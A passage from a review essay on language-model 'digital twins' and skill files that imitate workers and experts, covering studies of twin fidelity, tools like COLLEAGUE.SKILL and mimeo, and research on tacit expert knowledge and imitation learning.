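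The twins did pass a swap test. Ahn and colleagues reassigned the twins' predictions to other participants 10,000 times, and the reassigned predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variance. The twins therefore contained real information about the people they represented, though very little.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins misrepresented people.

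**Insufficient individuation** means that the twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to GPT-4.1's answers with no personal information (an average distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to the people's own answers (0.252). This comparison makes the twins look slightly less accurate than they were, because people are inconsistent. Participants' two answers to the original questions differed by an average of 0.183, so even a perfect copy's answers would probably have differed from theirs by a similar amount.

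Peng and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 further on participants' earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues found that this raised the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the participants' own spread, but more than halved its recovery of their particular reactions. Measuring only the spread would therefore have made the twins seem to have improved.

**Stereotyping** means relying too heavily on demographics. The twins with full records, which included hundreds of extra answers, differed from the demographic twins by only 0.132 of the scale, much less than they differed from the people they represented.

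These two distortions are the clearest signs of surface imitation, because a twin that shows them gives answers typical of people in general or of the person's group. The distortions are matters of degree, since the full records improved the correlation.

**Representation bias** means the twins were more accurate for some groups than others. They did best for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Some of this difference may come from the response scale, since a prediction on a seven-point scale can be off by at most three points for someone who answers in the middle, but by six for someone who answers at either end. GPT-4.1's default answers may also resemble those of educated moderates. A twin of such a person could then seem accurate without using the person's data, and only a comparison with the generic model would show this.

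**Ideological bias** means that the twins' opinions differed from people's in consistent directions. Their answers expressed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and described targeted advertising as less intrusive. This is a failure of fidelity but not really an example of surface imitation, because a good surface imitator would at least get people's typical opinions right.

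**Hyper-rationality** means that the twins showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people. Most of this also reflects the model's own ability, but one result looks like surface imitation. People often stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment on organ donation but none in a new experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 had learned the famous result from its training data.

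The participants themselves barely showed the effect in the organ-donation experiment. Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, estimated it at about four percentage points, which could be due to chance. The twins apparently reproduced the published finding rather than the behaviour of the people they were supposed to copy.

Users cannot easily correct for these distortions by intuition. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments, both for people and for their twins. The 95% confidence interval of the predictions contained the actual effect in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

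### People with extreme traits

A twin that stays close to typical answers will do worst on unusual people, and an average over everyone can hide this. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed the models separately on people with low, middling and high personality scores. They gave GPT-4 and three small open models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) the Facebook posts of 125 people and had each model complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would.

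The clearest example is openness, scored from 1 to 5. When GPT-4 answered one item at a time, its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large earlier survey. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter.

These users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25. A model that rated everybody as open would have produced much the same pattern. Gemma and Llama had an average error of 0.47 on openness without reading any posts, slightly lower than GPT-4's error after reading them.

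Large errors at the extremes could mean that the posts said too little about openness, rather than that the model ignored the person. Most people had written only a few hundred words. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this by giving the models each person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then answered fairly faithfully across the whole range for extraversion and neuroticism, and less consistently for the other traits. The smaller models often still drifted towards typical answers at one end of the range or the other, so missing information explained only part of their errors.

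These models are old or small, and Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones may do better. The method is still useful to the foundation, which could separately score the applications on which its reviewer is unusually harsh or generous.

### Twins with tidier personalities

Even if a twin's total score for a trait is right, its individual answers may relate to each other differently from a person's. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested whether personality questionnaires measure the same thing in twins as in people. Psychologists check this partly through each item's loading, which is how strongly the item correlates with the others that measure the same trait. For example, people who call themselves talkative usually call themselves outgoing too, but many don't.

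Zhang and Ma used DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B-it, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 Plus, and varied how much information each model was given about the person. On the first of two questionnaires, the twins' answers mostly grouped into the expected five traits. But the loadings, which measure how strongly each item is tied to a trait, never matched the human ones on every item. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often because the twins' loadings were stronger.

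Stronger loadings mean that the twins' answers fit a single trait more consistently than people's answers do. A novelist might produce the same result by deciding that a character is an extravert and answering every question accordingly, while a real extravert may love parties but hate speaking in meetings. This is a subtler kind of surface imitation, which gets the general description right but misses the exceptions. On the second questionnaire, from a study conducted during the Covid pandemic, fewer than half of the loadings differed, so the problem varies with the test.

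### How much could any model have predicted?

Some of the twins' failures may be due to the records. Peng and colleagues compared the twins with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and had the same records. XGBoost also had to learn from other participants' answers to each new question. It needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. The twins needed none, which is an advantage when nobody has answered the question yet.

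Even with 650 people's answers, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The best version of the twins, using GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, reached 0.232. Peng and colleagues conclude that the records contain limited information about how people will answer such questions, even though the records draw on decades of psychological research.

But the records contained more information than the twins used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simpler method, ridge regression, to the same records and other participants' answers. It explained 9.0% of the variance in people's differences from the average, about twice as much as the twins did. Because the regression also learned from other participants' answers, we can't tell how much of its advantage a better language model could match with the records alone.

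The main results rest on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, but several teams have since run newer models on the public data.

| Study | Newer models | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro | Explained 2.2–3.4% of the variance in differences from the average | 4.4% for GPT-4.1 |
| Zhang and Ma | Six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it | 67.8–72.0% accuracy on the original held-out questions | 71.7% in the original study |
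| Arbour and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Correlations of 0.13 and 0.37 in two of the new experiments | 0.20 and 0.38 for ridge regression |

Newer models reproduced more of the known biases in some cases. Zhang and Ma checked 16 effects that the original participants had shown. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, while the other models reproduced five to seven. Hyper-rationality remained a problem. In a guessing task where the best strategy was to pick the likelier option every time, all six models did so for every person they simulated, but only 30% of people did. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, while Gemma-4-31B-it refused 0.2% of the time.

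Wang and colleagues study whether twins can reduce the number of people a researcher has to survey. They tested GPT-5.4, Qwen models and Llama 4 Scout on what supporters of one American party think the other party's supporters believe. This question should have suited the twins, because knowing a person's party is directly relevant to it. The newer models improved on some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

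None of these tests used a model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5, with which Park and colleagues improved on their earlier simulations, so better results on this dataset are quite possible. Which information the model is given also seems to matter. Of the two experiments that Arbour and colleagues chose, the one with the higher correlation was about choosing a green energy plan, and the participants' records included a questionnaire on environmental attitudes. Zhang and Ma found that a model given only the information most closely related to personality did nearly as well as one given the whole record. A few dozen of the reviewer's past verdicts on similar applications would probably help the foundation more than hundreds of her answers to general questions.

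## Coworkers and public experts turned into agent instructions

Many employers have records of their workers' past judgements in chats, documents and comments on other people's work. A free tool that went viral in China in spring 2026 turns such records into instructions for an AI agent, a language model that uses software to carry out tasks. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it on a whim in under four hours, as Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill*. He meant it for when "your colleague quit, leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs". Within days, users of the code-sharing site GitHub had endorsed it with nearly 15,000 stars, according to Caixin (2026). Young workers worried about their jobs shared it as a meme, and enthusiasts uploaded similar instructions, called skills, for Steve Jobs and the Buddha.

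A "skill" here is a folder of written instructions, a format Anthropic introduced in 2025. An agent normally sees only a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a task seems to call for it.

### Separate files for work and manner

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the user names a coworker and supplies material such as Slack or WeChat messages, emails, design documents and code reviews (comments on another programmer's work). A language model uses this material to write the coworker's procedures, standards and rules of thumb into a file called work.md, and their tone and ways of dealing with people into persona.md. The tool combines the two into one set of instructions, but also produces a version of each that an agent can use alone.

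The work file for a software engineer might contain an instruction to check a program's login system, its handling of bad input and its protection of sensitive data before anything minor. The work file for the foundation's reviewer might contain a warning about plans that depend on one untried instrument, and the manner file might contain an instruction to begin every report with the applicant's strengths.

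The work file resembles the rules that knowledge engineers once wrote, except that a model infers it from records, much as GPT-4o inferred teaching steps from tutors' replies in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. The file will therefore lack any cue that the records omit. Having two files makes testing easier, because the foundation's agent can be run with the work file alone and then with both. If its verdicts are the same, the manner file affects only the style of its reports.

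Zhou and colleagues expect the first version to contain mistakes, so the user can object in ordinary language, for instance by telling the tool that the coworker would never use a certain phrase or would have resisted a request. When an objection is about the work, the tool rewrites the relevant section of the work file. If it concerns manner, the tool records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. The tool keeps the previous version so the user can go back.

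The target person may have left the company, so a colleague often has to correct the file, as friends do for a sideload of someone who has died. The file may then gradually drift toward the colleague's idea of the person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can introduce the editor's bias and make disputed evidence look settled. The foundation could first test whether the colleague can predict the reviewer's verdicts on held-out applications. A colleague who did no better than the generic baseline could teach the model little about the reviewer's decisions.

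### What the makers claim

By 28 May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars. Its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, and those skills had more than 100,000 stars between them. Zhou and colleagues say these counts measure how widely the skills have spread and are not evidence of fidelity or better work.

Their claims are about the files, which users can read, correct, restore to an earlier version and install in several different agents. They do not claim that a file models a person faithfully or improves anyone's work, and they report no test of either. They leave this to later studies, which could test whether a colleague's skill catches the same problems in a review as the colleague would. They also recommend comparing the full skill, the work file alone and the manner file alone, all built from the same records.

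*When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about what the manner half preserves. The researchers created profiles of 50 fictional people, simulated 50 conversations between each person and an AI assistant, and ran the conversations through a pipeline adapted from the part of COLLEAGUE.SKILL that writes the manner file. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the resulting files reflected 88% of the details of communication style in the original profiles and 71% of the personality traits, but only 21% of the details about education, work and experience.

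The result shows that a manner file can preserve much of how somebody talks and little of what they have learned from experience. This isn't a fault in the tool, because the file is meant to record manner. The simulated conversations also made style easy to find, because the researchers required the questions' wording to reflect each person's traits. Xiang and colleagues measured resemblance by facts and vocabulary, and did not score decisions or test the work file.

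### Employers, workers and executives

Some employers have started building AI versions of their workers without waiting for fidelity tests. Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026) reports that a gaming and media company in Shandong province used a former employee's chat logs, documents and decision-making habits to build an AI avatar to do his job. A later Caixin cover story (2026) describes companies asking workers to turn their intuition and experience into prompts and workflows that will remain after they leave. One intern at a large technology company was supposedly writing animation scripts, but her real task was to teach an AI to write with a human feel, which often took longer than writing the scripts herself.

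It is unclear who owns such knowledge. City News Service quotes Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University as saying that tacit knowledge should in principle belong to the individual, but that the boundaries need clearer rules. In *When workers become ‘skills’*, Qian and Yu (2026) point out that data-protection law mainly covers personal data and intellectual-property law covers authored works, and that a person's way of judging fits neither category. They add that people may take a skill's output as the view of the person it imitates, who usually has no way to correct it.

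Workers have also fought back with a tool called Anti-Distill, which strips valuable knowledge out of a skill file but leaves its structure intact, so that a worker can hand over a file that looks complete. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for workers whose employers already hold their records. The system infers the worker's position on 16 traits, such as orderliness and assertiveness, and writes new messages that display the opposite of each. An employer who used those messages as held-out cases would be testing the model against behaviour the worker had faked.

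Some people have copied themselves voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Circle, built a "Jeremy Allaire skill" from his interviews, public writing and internal communications. More than 1,000 employees can try ideas on it before taking them to him. Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts a podcast on product management, sends people who want advice to a chatbot that has about 100 conversations a day.

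Allaire was impressed by how well his skill captured the way he thinks and writes. But an employee who drops an idea because of the skill's feedback needs to know whether Allaire would have given the same feedback.

### A file built from a public expert's writings

*mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) tested a related tool of the same name more thoroughly. Kassis works at K-Dense, the company that released the tool. Given only a person's name, mimeo searches for their essays, talks, interviews and papers, keeps up to 25 sources, and extracts principles, rules of thumb and quotations. It then writes these up as instructions for an agent.

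The tool drops any quotation that it cannot match to the source text, which removed 41 of 311 quotations in eight trial runs. When Kassis switched this check off for three experts, two of the 36 quotations in their files were invented and attributed to living people. A match shows only that the words appear in the source, and one genuine quotation still carried the wrong source with the check on.

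Kassis wanted to know whether such a file gives an agent access to the expert's statements, a recognisable persona or the expert's judgement. The main tests used files for four well-known AI researchers: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, worked under four main conditions:

- no file;
- a one-line persona, which named the expert and told the agent to reason as that person would;
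- a profile of the expert that a language model had written from memory, without looking anything up;
- the researched mimeo file.

Two tests added a fifth condition, in which a simple keyword search fetched passages from the same sources that mimeo had used.

The from-memory profile is the central control. A language model's training data includes a great deal of text by and about Karpathy, so an agent may sound like him without any research. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote both the profiles and the mimeo files, in the same format and at about the same length. If the mimeo file does no better than the profile, the test has detected no benefit from the research, and the agent may be relying on a stereotype the model already had.

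A tie would not prove the stereotype wrong, since a model's memory of a famous person may be quite accurate. The test would need a different control for an unknown person. The foundation could ask a model to describe a typical senior reviewer of chemistry grants, then check whether the file built from its own reviewer's reports predicts her verdicts better than that description.

### Knowing, sounding and deciding

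Language models from four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek) graded the answers, but only two of them scored the planted faults. Kassis accepted a finding only when every model assigned to a test agreed. The table gives the range of the models' scores, except in the first row, which comes from a single grader.

| Test | No file | One-line persona | From-memory profile | mimeo file | Keyword search |
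|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure questions answered correctly, out of 20 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 17 |
| Obscure questions answered with a wrong position, out of 20 | 0 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Expert identified from short advice | – | 67–83% | 71–96% | 63–92% | – |
| Planted faults found in engineering tasks | 95–97% | 94–96% | 96–97% | 95–96% | – |
| New scenarios decided as expected | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% | 94–100% |

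Kassis acknowledges that mimeo's perfect score on the obscure questions means little, because he wrote the questions from the same material that went into the files. Nearly all asked for a particular phrase or quotation. Keyword search also did well, and with only 20 questions the difference between it and mimeo could be due to chance.

Without a file, the agent never gave a wrong position on these questions and tended to admit that it didn't know. With either persona, it sometimes guessed. When asked what Kaiming He considers the most important discovery of deep learning, it named residual connections, the network design he is famous for. According to the source, his answer is that what a network learns on one task transfers to others. The numbers are small, but all four graders recorded the same pattern. A foundation that told a model to answer as its reviewer, without giving it her reports,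 might get the same kind of confident guess.

For the second question, the agent answered six short requests for advice, such as how a first-year doctoral student should choose a thesis topic. Judges then tried to identify which of the four experts it was imitating, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Every persona was easy to recognise, but every judge found the from-memory profile at least as recognisable as the mimeo file, so a recognisable voice didn't show that the research had added anything.

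The agent also sounded less like the expert when it was given more material. When Kassis attached about 7,000 characters of background to the same requests, correct identifications fell by 18 to 23 percentage points. The judges had to read the background too, which may explain part of the drop. On engineering tasks that came with their own materials, judges identified the expert behind the mimeo answers only 25% to 31% of the time. Grant applications are long, so an agent assessing them might also sound less like the reviewer, but that would not matter if it still reached her verdicts.

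Kassis tested judgement in two ways. In the first, the agent looked for 21 faults he had planted in four engineering tasks, such as a program that trains a model badly. It found nearly all of them without any file. These tasks also had little to do with what distinguishes one expert from another.

The second test came closer. Kassis wrote 16 scenarios that each called for a principle from one expert's work without naming the expert. In one, the agent had to decide whether to keep tuning a failing 100-layer network or rebuild it with residual connections. To get full marks, the agent had to make the expected choice and give the reasoning behind the principle. With no file, it got full marks in at least 15 of the 16 scenarios under every grader.

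The principles had become ordinary good practice, so almost none of the scenarios could distinguish an agent that had fully absorbed He's judgement from one with no information about him. Kassis concludes that whether judgement transfers remains an open question, since the test gives no evidence either way. Kassis recommends mimeo only as a compact reference on a person's public work.

He also asked the judges which of two answers sounded more like the expert. Across 112 pairs, two judges significantly preferred the one-line and from-memory personas to mimeo, and two found no difference. This may be because each judge compares the answers with its own memory of the expert, which is probably much like the memory behind the profile. The stereotype would then seem more authentic than a less familiar fact about the person.

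Even a good file has no effect if the agent doesn't open it. In the main tests, the agent always saw the file, but when Kassis installed the files as ordinary skills, the agent opened them in only five of 16 runs and never opened Sutton's.

### Scoring a file against later decisions

Kassis proposes that the next test of public experts use decisions on which the expert's documented view differs from the model's default, with raters who know the expert's work. For experts whom researchers can interview or watch at work, he suggests withholding later cases from the agent and comparing its choices on them with the expert's. The comparison would include which cues each notices and when each decides the evidence is sufficient.

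No study from 2026 appears to have scored a skill file against an expert's later decisions in this way. The nearest is *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026), which used 206 recorded sessions of 13 software developers working with coding agents. The researchers built a skill file for each developer from a random 80% of that developer's sessions and tested it on the rest. An agent redid each held-out task while a language model played the developer and prompted it for whatever was still missing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the result out of 100.

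| Instructions given to the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.3 |
| File for that developer | 67.6 |
| File for another developer, chosen at random | 67.8 |
| One file drawn from all 13 developers | 68.4 |
| One file drawn from the other 12 developers | 68.4 |

A stranger's file worked as well as the developer's own, and a file drawn only from other people worked slightly better than either. Two annotators compared 91 statements from a sample of the developers' own files with those developers' recorded sessions and found at least weak support for about 87%, so the files were not simply inaccurate. But most of the benefit seems to have come from advice that would help any developer.

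The experiment resembles a swap test, but it measured whether the agent completed the task. A personal file could make the agent's choices more like the developer's without helping it complete more tasks. For example, the developer might prefer small changes where large ones would work equally well.

Personal files did better when the developer had often done similar work. On the 12 held-out tasks where the developer's own file drew on at least six related sessions, it beat a stranger's file by 8.9 points and the pooled file by 5.7. Twelve tasks are too few to be conclusive, and the advantage could have come from information about the kind of task as well as about the developer. To separate the two, Huang and colleagues would have to compare the agent's choices with the developer's.

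## Why know-how that experts cannot state is hard to capture

Collins sorted tacit knowledge by the reason nobody had stated it. Anyone modelling an expert also needs to know where the knowledge gets lost, because the remedies differ. The expert may give the wrong reasons for her judgements. The records may leave out something she noticed, or contain too few unusual cases to show how she would decide one. If the model makes a series of decisions, an early mistake may lead it into situations the expert never faced.

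### The reasons people give

The foundation's interviews with its reviewer can explain her verdicts only if she knows what influences them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know what influences their judgements. In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost all of them denied that it had mattered.

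Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, was closer to reviewing applications. Women read a long file about somebody applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each rating. The researchers worked out the actual effects by comparing the ratings from readers of different versions. They also asked observers, who had seen no file, how such facts would affect the ratings.

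| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good, correlating with the actual effects at 0.98. On the other ratings both groups did badly. Nisbett and Wilson reversed Polanyi's phrase, writing that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". They concluded that the readers, like the observers, had asked themselves what would plausibly affect such a rating rather than looking inward, and that for intelligence the plausible answer happened to be right.

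Nisbett and Wilson gave the same explanation for why the weights that clinicians and stockbrokers report are partly accurate. Professionals learn formal rules about which signs matter, and can recite them without looking inward. Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking a professional which weights a colleague uses. If those weights predict her own judgements as well as the weights she reports for herself, she has shown no special knowledge of her own judgement.

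The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each correlation in the table rests on five facts, and an average effect across a group doesn't show what influenced any one reader. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit they predicted the effects no better than the participants did.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position may not have caused the choices in the stocking experiment. Shoppers may have looked from left to right, switching to each new pair if it was as good as the last. A shopper who did this would usually end up with a pair on the right, and could sincerely deny choosing it for its position. A philosopher's commentary on their article adds that because the stockings were identical, shoppers had no good reason to report, so any reason they gave would be wrong.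 *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection have confused a decision process with its psychological causes. That argument may defend introspection, but the foundation still needs the causes, because it wants to know what would change the reviewer's verdict.

A more direct test found much better self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then say how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these stated weights and weights fitted to the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of school choice, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research. Observers who saw all of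 one person's choices and earned more for accuracy did worse than that person at estimating the weights, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their choices that others can't work out by observing them.

But Morris and colleagues gave people the list of attributes, so the test could not detect an influence missing from it. They also told people at the start to notice how they were choosing. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. The reviewer has no such list, and the foundation will probably interview her long after she made most of her decisions.

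It could ask her to think aloud as she reads, which the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon considered more trustworthy than explaining a decision afterwards. It could also check whether her stated reasons predict her verdicts. Fitting a model to the verdicts alone avoids the problem, but a simple equation may miss some of her skill, as Goldberg's probably did.

### Heat and quiet

Recorded verdicts don't help capture an expert's judgement if the record omits the cue behind them. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. They examined 156 points at which a commander could have acted in more than one way. At over 80% of these points, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do. Commanders compared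 options at fewer than 12%.

One captain led his crew into a burning house and told them to spray the flames they could see. The water had little effect, and the room was unusually hot and unusually quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everybody out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water didn't fit the usual pattern of a fire.

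The captain could feel the heat partly because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. An ordinary log would record only that the crew went in, used water and left. A model could not learn when to leave from thousands of such logs, because two fires can have the same log and feel different to the captain.

The same limit applies to the foundation. Suppose the reviewer funds 70% of the applications that look alike on file and rejects the other 30%, based on what she has heard from colleagues. A model given only the files cannot tell these applications apart, so the best it can do is always predict "fund", which is right 70% of the time however many examples it has. If the reviewer would give the same verdicts again, her retest agreement would be 100%, so none of the model's errors would be due to noise in her verdicts.

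Writing the cue down doesn't always help. At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. The commander climbed up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to an inexperienced person. He agreed and ordered everybody off. Someone who read only the word "spongy" in a record could not tell whether it was a warning or a beginner's mistake.

Better questions can recover some of these cues. Klein and colleagues first let each commander tell the whole story, then rebuilt the timeline and asked what he had known at each point and how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong. The answers are still memories, and the captain's was ten years old, so they could contain the errors that Nisbett and Wilson described. Klein and colleagues treat the answers as a source of hypotheses. Cameras and sensors don't depend on memory, but somebody has to guess in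 advance what to measure. The cues should be easier to capture in grant reviewing than in firefighting, because most of what a reviewer judges is on paper.

### Cases that seldom come up

Even complete records may say little about unusual cases. Suppose two ways of judging applications give the same verdict 98% of the time and differ on the other 2%. If the foundation picks 50 applications at random, the probability that none of them shows the difference is

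0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If two policies differ on 2% of applications, a random sample of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no evidence about which one the reviewer follows. It would take 149 applications to bring that chance below 5%. If the policies differed on only 0.5% of applications, a sample of 50 would miss every difference 78% of the time. Even at the 2% rate, a reviewer who reads 100 applications a year would meet only about two on which the policies differ, and those two might have little in common.

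The foundation may most want her judgement on these applications. One of Klein's commanders arrived at a highway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign. The standard equipment was a harness that attaches from the front, but she was face down. He imagined turning her over, saw that it would endanger her and his crew, and rejected the harness. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. He had decided within a minute of arriving. A model trained on records of ordinary rescues would probably have wrongly predicted the harness, despite being right about nearly every rescue in those records.

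The woman slipped through the belt, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he should have used a rope, but a model that faithfully reproduced his judgement that day would still have chosen the belt.

Collecting more ordinary cases is a slow remedy. Klein and colleagues tried riding along to fires, but decided that the events were too rare to justify keeping observers on call. Instead, they asked commanders to describe their most challenging incidents. The foundation could likewise search its archive for difficult applications or write new ones, but only for the kinds of difficulty that somebody has thought of.

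### Small mistakes that lead somewhere new

The reviewer's verdict on one application usually has little effect on the next, but an agent doing a longer job makes many decisions, and each one helps to determine what it faces later. Errors can therefore compound, as they can for a model trained to drive by copying a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the road, so the examples don't show how to recover from the edge. If the model drifts slightly, it reaches a position it has never seen and is more likely to steer badly again.

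In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get:

model's expected total cost ≤ expert's expected total cost + εT²

where

- T is the number of decisions in the sequence;
- ε is the average probability that the model chooses differently from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert's own choices lead to;
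- the cost of each step lies between 0 (nothing goes wrong) and 1 (the worst outcome).

The bound grows with the square of T because both the chance of a mistake and the loss that can follow it grow with T. The chance that the model makes any mistake over the whole sequence is at most εT. After its first mistake, the model may face unfamiliar situations, where training on the examples gives no guarantee about its behaviour, so its loss could be the maximum of 1 at each of up to T steps. Multiplying εT by T gives εT².

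With an error rate of 1% and 20 decisions, the extra loss could be as high as 0.01 × 20² = 4. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would be at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. With 100 decisions, the first bound rises to 100, which is the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so it rules nothing out. These are worst cases, and the extra loss grows more slowly in jobs where a mistake is easy to put right.

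For a single verdict, T is 1 and the bound is ε, so compounding mistakes pose little risk to the foundation if its model only judges finished applications. The risk would be greater if an agent also corresponded with applicants. Suppose the reviewer always asks about the budget first, but the agent asks about staffing. The applicant rewrites the plan in reply, and the agent then has to judge a kind of revision that the reviewer's files don't contain.

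Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy in 2011. The model acts, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the researchers add her answers to the training data. They then retrain the model and repeat the process. In a racing game, a model trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track, while one trained with this method stopped falling off after 15 rounds. The method needs the expert's help throughout, so the foundation would have to begin before its reviewer retires.

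### Learning without stated rules

Polanyi held that skilled people can't focus on the details they rely on without disrupting the skill. A pianist who starts watching his own fingers, for example, may get confused and have to stop. If Polanyi is right, even patient questioning won't bring out the whole skill.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that experts don't follow rules, even unconsciously. Beginners follow rules, but with experience they learn to see a whole situation as similar to earlier ones and respond directly. An expert pressed for rules falls back on the ones beginners learn. The brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that one strong player could manage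 without much conscious calculation, but it can't show that his brain was following no rules.

If Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers are right, engineers who wrote down experts' rules inevitably missed part of what the experts knew, but a machine might still acquire the skill another way. In 2014 the economist David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly, since a programmer can't write down rules that nobody can state. He described machine learning as a way around this difficulty, because a program can infer what to do from examples. The chess models learned to predict individual players' moves in this way, without anybody describing how those players think. This is consistent with Polanyi's view that apprentices who follow a master's example pick up rules that the master himself doesn't know.

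The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati accepts that AI can now acquire tacit skills by learning from examples. In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), he complains that researchers now make systems learn from data even what people could simply tell them. This is a problem for unusual cases, which the data may not include. If the reviewer would never fund a project led by a trustee's relative, she can say so in one sentence, but her verdicts might include no example.

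A model that learns from examples of an expert's verdicts avoids the problem of misreported reasons, but a digital twin built from interviews does not. Learning from examples still cannot restore missing cues. A model trained on the captain's log would have no information about the heat that an apprentice standing nearby could have felt.

Unusual cases also remain a problem, because a learner without stated rules needs relevant examples. Autor reported that some researchers suspected machine learning would be right on average but miss the most informative exceptions. Today's language models handle unfamiliar cases much better than the systems he was writing about, because they have learned from what millions of people have written. But when the reviewer's own record has no relevant examples, the model uses that general knowledge to predict what a sensible reviewer would do, which is close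 to the generic baseline. The reply to Polanyi also cannot remove compounding mistakes, because they arise in learning from examples.

### Different values, same verdicts

Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, argues that a model of an expert should reconstruct the expert's interpretations and values as well as their actions, because similar actions can come from different reasoning. On Yuan's account, experts interpret a situation through conflicts between their commitments, such as tradition against innovation, and settle these conflicts into stable values that guide what they do.

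Yuan concludes that behaviour alone cannot reveal the reasoning behind it. The illustration uses two invented jade carvers and 12 kinds of stone that differ in their cracks, colour and shape. One carver treats a crack as a natural feature to follow, and the other as a defect to remove. Given the same stones, their sequences of actions differ at 68% of the steps.

The example doesn't support that conclusion. Anyone who watched the two carvers could tell them apart, and a model trained on one carver's actions could learn to predict them without representing the carver's values. Yuan also made up the carvers' priorities, so their disagreement isn't evidence about real experts. To show that behaviour doesn't determine which values a person holds, Yuan would need two carvers who act alike for different reasons.

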